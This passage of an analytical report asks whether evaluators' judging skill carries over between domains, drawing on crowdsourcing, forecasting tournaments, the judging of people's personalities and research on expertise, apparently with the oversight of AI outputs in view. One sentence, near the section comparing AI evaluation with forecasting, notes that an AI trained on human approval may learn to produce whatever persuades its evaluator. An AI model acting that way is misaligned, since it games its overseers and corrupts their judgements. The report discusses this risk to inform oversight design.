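Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by the clues that people had to notice. Petunias, the fish and the elephants differ from similar species in colour and shape, whereas planes differ in size. To identify Lenten roses or marigolds, people had to look at the shape of the petals and stamens. The explanation is plausible, but people also had to look at shape to identify foxes, which had the lowest correlation of all. Skill with animals predicted skill with flowers well in one group and hardly at all in the other.

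The estimates are also too uncertain to support such fine comparisons. With 27 people, an ordinary correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.74, which includes the figures for fish and elephants. The published estimates come instead from a statistical model that started from random values between 0 and 1 and adjusted them in 50 small steps. Random values in that range average 0.5, and the six published estimates average 0.475, so some of them may still reflect their starting values.

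The experiment is more useful for comparing selection with training. In each round, the volunteers answered questions about the new flower and then saw the correct answers. The selection method then dropped the weaker half, and this continued until seven of the 27 remained. When selection used only their answers about petunias, the chosen seven answered 77.1% of separate test questions correctly. Adding their record in the earlier domains raised this to 78.1%, and also modelling how fast each person learned raised it to 79.8%. The best possible choice of seven would have scored 91.4%.

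The gain from past domains was therefore one percentage point. Seven people answered at most 30 test questions each, so one point is about two answers. In the second group, the same step raised accuracy from 94.4% to 95.0%, but giving everyone the same number of questions and taking the top scorers achieved 95.6%.

Training made a far larger difference. After ten questions with the answers revealed, the average accuracy of all the volunteers rose from 55% to 79% in the first group and from 65% to 85% in the second. There was no untrained group for comparison, and the later questions may have been easier, so training may not explain the whole increase. But the 27 people in the first group, most of whom the method would have rejected, were about as accurate on average after training as the seven it selected.

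Sun and colleagues also calculated when training pays for itself, assuming that a training question costs as much as a real one. If training raises accuracy from *a* to *a′*, a trained worker produces more correct labels for the same money once the number of real questions exceeds the number of training questions multiplied by *a / (a′ − a)*. With ten training questions, that threshold is about 23 real questions in the first group and 33 in the second. A laboratory that needs hundreds of judgements in a simple new domain would therefore do better to train its evaluators than to select them by their past records, though ten training questions would help much less in a domain such as law.

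### One test for several tasks

The experiment in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* suggests why a test on one task can work for another. Both tasks used farm-camera pictures of cattle. In the easy task, workers looked for a balloon-like membrane behind a cow. In the hard task, they decided whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the picture.

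| Workers admitted | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Those who passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Those who passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

The people who had passed the hard test did best on both tasks, even though the easy test matched the easy task exactly. The researchers suggest that the tests may have measured how diligently people answer. The pass marks support this, because someone clicking at random would get the required eight out of ten on the easy test about 5% of the time, but the required five out of seven on the hard test only about 1% of the time. The hard test was therefore better at keeping out people who weren't trying, whichever task they did next.

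Testing may also have selected people who were better at judging cattle, since the two tasks shared a domain. The groups that passed a test had only 16 to 26 members. The accuracies are for labels that combined three workers' answers, so they don't show how much individual workers differed.

### Approval ratings

Requesters often skip testing and rely on a worker's approval rating, the share of the worker's past tasks that requesters accepted. This assumes that a worker's conduct on one task carries over to any other. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) checked this assumption on two language tasks. In one, 216 workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a document. In the other, 224 workers rated how positive or negative ten short texts were.

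On both tasks, workers with ratings below 99% did clearly worse. In the document task, fewer than a quarter of them met the study's standard for good work. In a follow-up limited to people with a rating of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, 65% met it. A small difference in rating mattered on two quite different tasks, which suggests that something general carries over between them.

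The number of approved tasks predicted performance less consistently. Among workers with ratings of 99% or more, those with more approvals did better on the document task, but on the other task, those in the middle of the range did worst. Each group had only 12 to 15 workers, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Experienced workers may also have been better at avoiding unsuitable work. In the document task, 657 people opened the task and returned it without pay, and this was more common in the groups that performed well. A good record may partly reflect a worker's ability to judge when to decline a task, which won't help a laboratory that assigns the work itself.

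Approval ratings have since become a poor filter. Requesters seldom reject work, partly because checking it takes time and many ethics boards require researchers to pay every participant. Careless workers therefore keep excellent ratings. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (Wang, Jui and Thorpe, 2025) describes earlier research in which 12.4% of participants gave usable answers when the study required a 95% rating and 50 completed tasks. Raising the requirement to 98% and 1,000 tasks increased this only to 31.3%.

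Some ratings don't belong to the person doing the work. Wang, Jui and Thorpe found advertisements on Facebook for rented and second-hand Mechanical Turk accounts. They also ran two experiments in 2022, and about a third of the accounts in the first and more than half in the second appeared to belong to people running several at once. In the first experiment, many accounts shared unusual passwords, and one person seemed to control 57 accounts. All of the accounts had passed a filter requiring a rating of at least 95%.

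Duplicate and shared accounts also affect any attempt to measure whether accuracy carries over between tasks. If one careless person holds 57 accounts, they will appear in a study as 57 evaluators who do badly at everything, which raises the correlation between tasks. If two people share a rented account, its scores on two tasks may come from different workers, which would lower the correlation.

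Closer vetting still identifies better workers. CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit participants, has sorted about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers using attention tests, technical checks and complaints from researchers. In later testing, workers it had approved answered an average of 5.3 out of six reading questions correctly, compared with 3.6 for those it had blocked. They also did better at describing pictures and solving commonsense puzzles. But many blocked workers seem to have been people outside the United States posing as Americans, some of whom may have struggled with English. Fluency helps with almost any task written in English, so results like these can reflect fluency rather than diligence.

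### Is it effort that carries over?

The average correlation of 0.65 among the 54 text workers could in principle come entirely from a mixture of careful and careless people. None of these studies reports the correlation with and without the careless workers, but the example from the previous section shows how much could depend on them. In that example, the careful evaluators' accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the careless ones were right half the time. If the correlation in true accuracy across the whole group is 0.65, removing the careless workers leaves the following:

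| Share of careless workers in the group | Correlation among the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0 |

The share of careless workers in crowd studies is sometimes even higher. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested how well people and language models can tell whether "they" means one person or several, discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers because of inattention or poor quality. This raised the cost of usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33 per hundred, more than local students cost.

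Difficulty alone doesn't explain poor crowd work either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers each coded 20 texts from one of 14 published studies. The original human coders agreed with each other more on some studies than on others, but the crowd's agreement with them was low throughout. If difficulty were the only cause, the crowd should have agreed more with the original coders on the easier studies. Yet the crowd workers disagreed more about ambiguous texts than about clear ones, so at least some workers were reading the texts.

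The workers in Jung and Lease's records were probably more careful than this. They had high approval ratings at a time when ratings were more informative, and the 54 in the routing test had finished all three tasks. Random clickers also can't explain why the correlation looked strongest among the most accurate workers, since they would be among the least accurate. Some carry-over would therefore probably remain after removing them, but a laboratory with well-screened staff should expect a correlation below 0.65.

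Careful workers can also differ in effort, and the best evidence comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. Among workers who did at least 100 tasks of one kind, accuracy barely changed over weeks or months. People who wrote questions and answers about pictures, for example, started at 88.4% and ended at 87.5%. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an error of 3.4 points, about half the error from assuming that every worker was average.

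The researchers then tried to change how hard people worked. They gave 1,134 workers pictures with descriptions to check, and mixed in gold questions that anyone paying attention would get right, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress. Some workers had to get 96% of these right to have their work accepted, while others needed only 70%. If people do just enough to get paid, the second group should have done worse. The two groups scored almost the same, between 93% and 95%, even when workers could see their own scores and the threshold. Workers who fell below the 96% threshold tended to leave rather than improve.

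Because the gold questions needed little skill, they measured mostly diligence. The result suggests that diligence is fairly steady, at least on one task, and that a laboratory that raises its standard will change who works for it more than how they work. However, scores were already above 93%, which left little room for anyone to improve by trying harder. Anthropic's testers were less steady, refusing fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the crowd workers could stop whenever they were tired, and every batch they did contained gold questions.

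The same records allowed a direct test of carry-over, because twenty-five people had done at least 100 tasks of all three kinds: describing pictures, writing questions about them and checking other people's answers. But the paper compares only the average accuracy on each kind, which ranged from about 88% to 97%.

Measuring accuracy also fails to catch some workers who make little effort. About 7% of the workers who described pictures relied on sentences so general that they fitted almost any image. Their descriptions were correct, so their accuracy stayed high. An evaluator who writes the same safe comment about every AI response would be just as hard to catch by counting errors.

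### When a chatbot does the work

Chatbots allow workers who make no effort to give good answers, whereas until recently such workers usually gave bad ones. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes three studies from 2025 with 928 people on Prolific, another recruitment platform. Keystroke records showed that about 9% had submitted text they had probably not typed themselves. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, although their answers to questionnaires were less consistent.

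The rate of chatbot use depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave 250 people a short survey about drones and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted answers. It found such signs in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rating above 98%. When it asked people on Prolific not to use AI, it found no use. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copying and pasting reduced chatbot use but made the data worse.

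Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes research with much lower figures: fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for this research and built the detection tool, which outsiders cannot check. The research also focused mainly on programs that fill in surveys by themselves, so it doesn't rule out people pasting in chatbot answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of around 800 Prolific users admitted using chatbots for some of their survey work.

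Evaluators of AI outputs have the same opportunity. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, most often to evaluate model outputs. Of these researchers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a chatbot, mostly by their style or by how quickly the worker had finished. Researchers can't use style to detect chatbot use when an evaluator only clicks on the better of two responses.

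Copied answers can make accuracy seem to carry over between domains when it doesn't. Suppose nine out of 100 workers copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time in each of two domains, while the other 91 are the careful evaluators from the earlier example, with unrelated skills. Across the whole group, the correlation between true accuracy in the two domains is 0.36. The nine copiers would usually all be among the ten most accurate workers, so a laboratory that picked the top ten would mostly get the chatbot's answers. The copiers' accuracy in a third domain would depend on how good the chatbot was there. If the chatbot were the same model the laboratory wanted them to check, they would also tend to miss its mistakes.

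*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for what workers add beyond a chatbot. The requester puts some questions to a chatbot and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method checks whether a worker agrees with other workers more often on the same question than on different ones. Someone who only copies the chatbot gives the same answer throughout a group, so the difference is about zero. The method was the most dependable of those compared in tests on two sets of human labels with simulated cheating.

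The score still measures agreement, so workers who share a mistake of their own can do well on it. It works best against people who copy the chatbot or answer at random on some questions, and less well against people who form an opinion first and then combine it with the chatbot's answer. These people may be working diligently, but a high accuracy score would not show how well they could judge in a domain where the chatbot is weak.

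## General judgement and the evidence from forecasters and judges of people

Even among people who all make an effort to answer a question well, some judge it better than others. General judgement might explain this difference. The longest records of general judgement come from forecasting tournaments, where thousands of people give probabilities for questions about elections, oil prices and epidemics, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

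The argument that forecasting skill is partly general has three premises. People who forecast accurately in one period also do so in the next, so their accuracy isn't just luck. They forecast accurately on varied topics, so their accuracy doesn't come just from knowing one subject. Their accuracy also correlates with traits such as intelligence, which aren't tied to any topic.

### Superforecasters

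IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the best-known forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, launched by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, outperformed the others two years in a row.

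Forecasters gave each possible outcome a probability and could change it until the question closed. The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all outcomes:

*Brier score = Σ (probability given − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 75% to an event that happened scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

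Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into elite teams. In the first year, sixty people out of about 2,800 were chosen, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). The rankings were generally based on more than 100 questions over about nine months, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

A ranking like this reflects luck as well as skill, so top scorers usually fall back towards the average the next time (regression to the mean). The top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlated at 0.5 from one year to the next, the same people should average only 1.2 the following year. Yet *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for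 two years in a row, over hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics.

This is weaker evidence of lasting personal skill than it seems, because the superforecasters' working conditions improved once the project selected them. They joined teams of other top forecasters, and Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams shared more news and asked each other more questions than people in other groups. Good teammates could have offset the expected fall. The 2015 paper calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

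### Does accuracy last?

Ordinary forecasters provide a cleaner test. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people over two years and 199 questions, leaving out the elite teams. They scored each person relative to others on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. After the first 25 questions closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores differed by 0.54 on average, a large gap given that forecasters' overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.29. The scores had a test reliability of 0.88.

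However, some of the lasting differences between forecasters came from their circumstances. The researchers had randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, with or without training in probability, and many kept the same arrangement in the second year. Teamwork correlated with accuracy at 0.30 and training at 0.17. Together they account for about 12% of the variance in scores (0.30² + 0.17²), so most of the lasting differences must have had other causes.

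In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) split each of two later IARPA tournaments into an earlier and a later half and correlated people's accuracy across the halves. Among 326 volunteers in 2018, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. Among 547 paid Mechanical Turk workers in 2019, it was 0.54 to 0.66. The paid workers answered an average of 55 questions each, compared with 14 for the volunteers, so chance had less influence on the workers' scores. Careless workers may also have raised the workers' correlation, as they can in crowd work generally.

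Accuracy therefore lasts, but much less reliably than the superforecasters' record implies. If accuracy in one period has a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy in the next, people in the top 2% would lose more than half of their lead over the average.

### Does it hold across topics?

Forecasters answered questions on a wide range of topics, including whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device, who would win Taiwan's presidential election and whether bird flu would break out in China. Mellers and colleagues grouped the questions by region, format and how long they stayed open, and scored each person separately on each group. People who did well on one group tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying dimension accounted for much of the variation in scores.

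This is the closest the tournaments come to a cross-domain correlation. But the paper reports only that the correlations were positive and the share of variance was large, so readers can't calculate the size of the evaluator-by-domain interaction from it.

People also chose which questions to answer, and on average they answered 121 of the 199. The tournament's rules encouraged them to skip topics they knew less about than others did, because a skipped question earned their group's average score. Someone who knew nothing about Latin America could skip every question about it and never get a bad score on that topic. Evaluators who have to judge whatever they are given can't do this, so their rank order would probably change more from topic to topic than the forecasters' did.

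The topics were also less varied than they look. All were political or economic questions of the kind intelligence agencies ask, and anyone could research them in the news. Forecasting a Greek downgrade may have more in common with forecasting a Taiwanese election than judging medical answers has with judging Python code.

### Traits and track records

Before the tournaments, participants took tests of intelligence and political knowledge. They also filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. The table shows how the scores correlated with forecasting accuracy.

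| Trait | 2011–13 volunteers | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

The best single predictor of accuracy in the first tournament was a set of visual pattern puzzles, with a correlation of 0.23, or about 5% of the variance. The correlation may be higher in the general population, because the forecasters were cleverer than average and differed less from one another. The near-zero result for open-mindedness in 2019 means little, because that year's short questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.24.

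In the first tournament, political knowledge predicted accuracy as well as intelligence did, so some of the forecasters' skill was domain knowledge rather than general ability. Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. Scores on the pattern puzzles correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. General ability may help most while a task is new, which would make it useful to an evaluator who has just moved to another domain.

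Himmelstein and colleagues found that, in both tournaments, track record predicted accuracy better than any of these traits by the time 20 questions had been settled. They checked this by using forecasters' traits and earlier records to predict their accuracy on later questions. Predictions from traits alone correlated with actual accuracy at 0.22 in 2018 and 0.21 in 2019. Predictions from track record correlated at 0.41 and 0.55, and adding traits did not improve them. The top tenth of forecasters by traits would have been about 0.4 standard deviations more accurate than average, while the top tenth by track record would have been 0.7 to 1.0 more accurate.

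A track record also reflects diligence. In the 2018 tournament, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made was the best predictor of their future accuracy until 40 questions had been settled, after which past accuracy was the better predictor. In 2019, workers had to make at least five forecasts a session to get paid. They differed less in effort, and past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

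These records predicted accuracy on more questions of the same kind. Himmelstein and colleagues call it an open question whether their results would hold in other domains.

### Superforecasters on other tests

Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that organisations could use good forecasters for other analytical work. They base this on *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which gave superforecasters tests that involved no forecasting. The superforecasters came from fields as different as law, pharmacy and photography.

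The researchers ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some of the forecasters took both.

One exercise measured consistency and discrimination in how people interpret probability phrases. Participants read statements such as "It is likely that" China will seize a disputed reef, then gave their best estimate of the probability the phrase meant, and the lowest and highest it could mean. The exercise used five phrases, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", and five events in each survey. Consistency meant giving a phrase the same meaning whatever the event, with a narrow range of possible meanings, while discrimination meant placing "almost impossible" and "almost certain" far apart.

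The event affected all three groups about equally. But superforecasters gave narrower ranges in five of ten comparisons in the first survey and in all ten in the second. In the second survey, for example, their range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. They also put the two extreme phrases further apart in both surveys.

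The other exercises measured coherence, or whether a person's answers obey the rules of probability. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 80% of cancers but gives a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to say how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The correct answer is 7.8%, though many people say 80%. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it would test positive, so only 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer.

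| Task | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the facts that identify a message's sender | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a useless medical test | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Balls from two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
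| Cookies from two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters had the highest score on every task, though chance could explain their lead over both other groups on the first task and over regular forecasters on the third. On the last five problems, superforecasters who were wrong were generally as far off as other people who were wrong. More superforecasters knew or applied the rule for combining probabilities, which looks like a technique people can learn.

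### Why small correlations can produce a large one

Among all survey participants, consistency, discrimination and coherence were only weakly correlated (0.08 to 0.39, averaging 0.20). But when Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into a single score, it correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error in the combined score raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (0.82 in the paper's discussion). The researchers conclude that good judgement may be "a more unitary phenomenon than previously supposed".

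Both sets of figures can be right because averaging several measures cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. If *k* measures correlate with one another at *r*, and each correlates with superforecaster status at *v*, then:

*correlation of the combined score = v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))*

The second survey had three measures with an average *r* of 0.26, so the square root is 1.4. Three measures that each correlated with status at 0.43 would therefore give the reported 0.60.

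Comparing extreme groups also raises the correlation. Suppose the combined score and forecasting accuracy correlated at 0.3 across a whole population. The top 2% of forecasters, who average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy, would average about 0.7 standard deviations above it on the combined score. In a sample that was half superforecasters and half ordinary people, as in the first survey, the correlation would be about 0.35. The paper names the biserial formula, which treats group membership as a rough measure of a continuous skill and would give about 0.43. The reported 0.46 is therefore what one would expect if the correlation among people in general were 0.3 to 0.4.

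The groups differed in more than forecasting skill. The superforecasters worked in teams, while the regular forecasters in these surveys worked alone and had no training in probability. The project's training taught people to start from how often similar events happen, and ignoring those rates is the classic mistake in the breast cancer problem. The undergraduates were 17 years younger on average and had no degrees.

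Willingness to take part could also matter. In the first survey, 69% of invited superforecasters and 48% of invited regular forecasters replied. If superforecasters were keener, they may have worked harder on the puzzles. But if only the keenest regular forecasters replied, the surveys would understate the gap between the groups. Correcting for measurement error removes none of these differences, so 0.73 and 0.84 are poor estimates of how far an individual's skill carries over.

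Even the average correlation of 0.20 may be too high an estimate for a laboratory choosing among similar applicants. If two measures each correlate with status at 0.43, differences between groups could make them correlate with each other at 0.18 (0.43²) even if they were unrelated within each group. The average also includes the correlation between consistency and discrimination, which was the highest in each survey, but both measures came from the same answers about the same phrases. Without that pair, the average falls to 0.15.

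### Good judges of people

Personality psychologists ask a similar question about the "good judge", someone who is unusually accurate about other people. Some researchers doubt that such people exist, because individual differences in accuracy seem small. If good judges do exist, a person who is accurate about strangers' personalities should also be accurate about strangers' emotions.

*Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* (Jaksic and Schlegel, 2020) tested this with 121 participants. Each rated 30 strangers on eight traits, such as extraversion and intelligence, after seeing a photograph or a 30-second video. The strangers' own questionnaire answers and intelligence test scores served as ground truth. The participants then watched 83 clips of actors and chose which of 14 emotions each actor was showing. The table gives the correlation between accuracy on the two tasks for three ways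 of scoring the personality ratings.

| What the personality score measures | Test reliability | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking people on a trait | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Seeing how a person differs from the average person | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Ranking the traits of one person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The corrected figures of about 0.5 would mean that skill at judging people carries over substantially, but they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.48 for the raw 0.33 and 0.25 to 0.76 for the corrected 0.52. For the second row, the corrected interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.92. The participants were also barely accurate about personality, as their rankings of people on a trait correlated with the truth at only 0.06 on average.

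Earlier research had found a much weaker link between accuracy in judging personality and accuracy in judging emotions. A meta-analysis of three studies put the average correlation at 0.09. Jaksic and Schlegel think their result is higher because they used 30 strangers, while most earlier studies used only a few, and because they averaged over many traits. Their data support the second reason, since accuracy on a single trait correlated with accuracy on emotions at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.33 for all eight traits combined.

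They also gave participants a written test of which emotions people feel in various situations. Scores on this test correlated at 0.40 with recognising emotions in the clips but at only 0.08 with ranking people on traits. The two video tasks may therefore both depend on skill at reading faces, voices and gestures. That skill could help someone judge people without helping them judge a written answer.

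A much larger data set could settle whether good judges exist. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (Rau, Grosz and Back, 2025) describes Who Knows, a phone app in which users watch a short video of a stranger and answer five questions about that person. By autumn 2024 it had 9,671 registered users, 75 strangers and more than 700,000 judgements. Its 811 questions fall into four categories: values and attitudes, lifestyle and leisure, knowledge and skills, and emotions and relationships. For 307 of the questions, users predict whether the stranger knew the answer to a trivia question, and the ground truth is whether the stranger did.

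Researchers can use these data to check whether the same users are accurate in all four categories, and whether accuracy improves with practice, since the app shows users the right answers after every round. But the average user has played about 20 rounds, or 98 judgements, which is about 25 per category if they are evenly spread. In the earlier worked example, tests of 25 items had a reliability of 0.43. Most users have played fewer rounds than average, so the best evidence will come from the few who have played hundreds, and they may be unusually good at the game or keen on it.

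### One skill practised on many subjects

The main objection to the argument for general judgement is that forecasting questions share a format and a scoring rule. A forecaster can treat an election and an epidemic in the same way, by finding out how often such events happen, adjusting for the news, avoiding extreme probabilities and updating often. Success across many topics might then show mastery of one task rather than general judgement.

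The Brier score rewards forecasters whose confidence matches how often they are right, which ordinary accuracy ignores. Suppose two forecasters each pick the right side of yes-or-no questions 70% of the time, but one always gives the chosen side 70% and the other always gives it 95%. Their average Brier scores are 0.42 and 0.55, where lower is better, so the confident forecaster does worse than someone who always says 50%. If both were marking AI answers as right or wrong, they would be equally accurate. Benwell and colleagues found that people's confidence carried over between two simple tasks more strongly than their sensitivity did, so some of the stability in forecasting scores could come from stable confidence.

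That can't be the whole explanation. In the 2011–13 tournament, Mellers and colleagues also measured the share of days on which each person's forecast was on the right side of 50%. This share correlated with the Brier score at 0.89, so the people with good scores were mostly those who picked the right side more often. Part of this correlation may come from some people choosing easier questions, which improves both measures.

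The 2017 surveys don't resolve the objection either, because all of their tests involved probability or the value of evidence. They show that superforecasters reason well about uncertainty outside tournaments. To show that the skill is broader, researchers would need to test superforecasters on tasks such as finding flaws in contracts or computer programs.

### How much does judging AI outputs resemble forecasting?

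General judgement should help most in oversight work that is fairly similar to forecasting. The judge of a debate between AIs, for example, often can't check the answer directly and has to weigh incomplete evidence on an unfamiliar subject. If the judge also gives a probability that each side is right, those probabilities can be scored in the same way as a forecaster's. An evaluator who has time to look up a disputed factual claim does similar work.

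Other oversight tasks have less in common with forecasting tournaments. Tournament questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, and forecasters could return to them, while the students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues had ten minutes for each one. Following the news or asking how often programs fail also can't reveal a silent defect in a particular program. A good forecaster who can't read code might correctly estimate that 30% of a model's programs are faulty but be unable to tell which ones.

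Forecasters also rarely face an opponent. Rating agencies don't set Greek bond ratings to fool forecasters, and teammates in the Good Judgment Project shared their reasons to help one another. An AI system trained on human approval may learn to produce whatever persuades the evaluator, so a forecaster's habit of shifting their view towards a well-argued case could become a weakness.

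## Domain knowledge and the limits of expertise

The forecaster who can't read code has good general judgement but lacks domain knowledge. On one view of expertise, domain knowledge matters far more than general judgement. To judge an output well, a person has to know what a right answer looks like. People learn this case by case, by making judgements and finding out whether they were right, and what they learn in one domain helps them little in the next. If this view is correct, an evaluator's accuracy in one domain should only weakly predict their accuracy in another.

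### Recognising a right answer

People can sometimes recognise an answer that they could not have produced. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone accepts it once they hear it. Similarly, an evaluator who could not have written a legal argument may still be able to open the case it cites and see that the passage it quotes is not there.

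People don't always check an answer, even when they can. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. About half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. They knew enough arithmetic to find the mistake, so more domain knowledge would not have helped them.

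Domain knowledge matters most when nothing in the output reveals the error. A meal plan that recommends the wrong nutrient can read as smoothly as a correct one. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality, so a fluent wrong answer may be especially convincing to someone who doesn't know the subject. Silent defects in code pose the same problem, which may be why advanced programmers fixed more of them than beginners did in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

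### Where experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They agreed that experience produces real skill only when the signs a person can observe are reliably linked to what happens next, and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions. Strong players learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and they find out within hours whether their moves worked. Fire commanders can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse. Stock pickers have much less to learn from, because a share's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

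*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had used similar conditions to explain why some researchers, having studied different professions from the others, admired experts while the others didn't. Experienced people performed well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors. They performed poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful experts mostly judged things that stay the same, did similar tasks repeatedly and received feedback, while the unsuccessful ones mostly had to predict human behaviour.

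*Expertise in Clinical Psychology* compared how well people at five levels of training diagnosed a written case of social phobia. Intermediate students did much better than novices, but experienced therapists did no better than the intermediate students.

Evaluating AI outputs often fails to meet these conditions. Someone who picks the better of two answers may never learn which one was correct. The signs of a bad answer can also change with each new model. They may have changed for the students in Wen and colleagues' study, who misjudged more programs after the model was trained with RLHF. Dermatologists learn a great deal about skin in the clinic, but they don't get practice there at spotting a language model's mistakes.

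Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and confirmed his hunches. A laboratory that tells evaluators they are right whenever they agree with the majority risks a milder form of this problem, because it will teach them any mistake the majority shares.

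### Expert in one part of the job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal among professionals. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell which company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced.

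A job title is a poor way for a laboratory to define a domain. A physician may be excellent at diagnosing patients in person but only average at judging whether a written answer would mislead a patient. The laboratory may not be able to tell the difference from credentials, since professions often identify their experts by reputation. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* instead includes reproducible superior performance in its definition of expertise.

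### From one medical case to the next

Researchers studying doctors first looked for a general problem-solving ability, and they found that experts and novices used much the same strategy of forming and testing hypotheses. But in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that skill on one problem only weakly predicted skill on another. The correlations in diagnostic accuracy between problems were only about 0.1 to 0.3. Researchers call this case specificity. According to *Clinical Reasoning*, it is the most reproducible result in the field, and doctors are inconsistent even across problems with the same diagnosis.

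These correlations seem to show that medical skill is very narrow. But a single case is a very short test, and short tests hide carry-over. If any two cases correlate at *r*, then average scores on two sets of *k* cases from the same mix of subjects correlate at:

*correlation between sets = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

| Correlation between two single cases | Between two sets of 5 cases | Between two sets of 20 cases |
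|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

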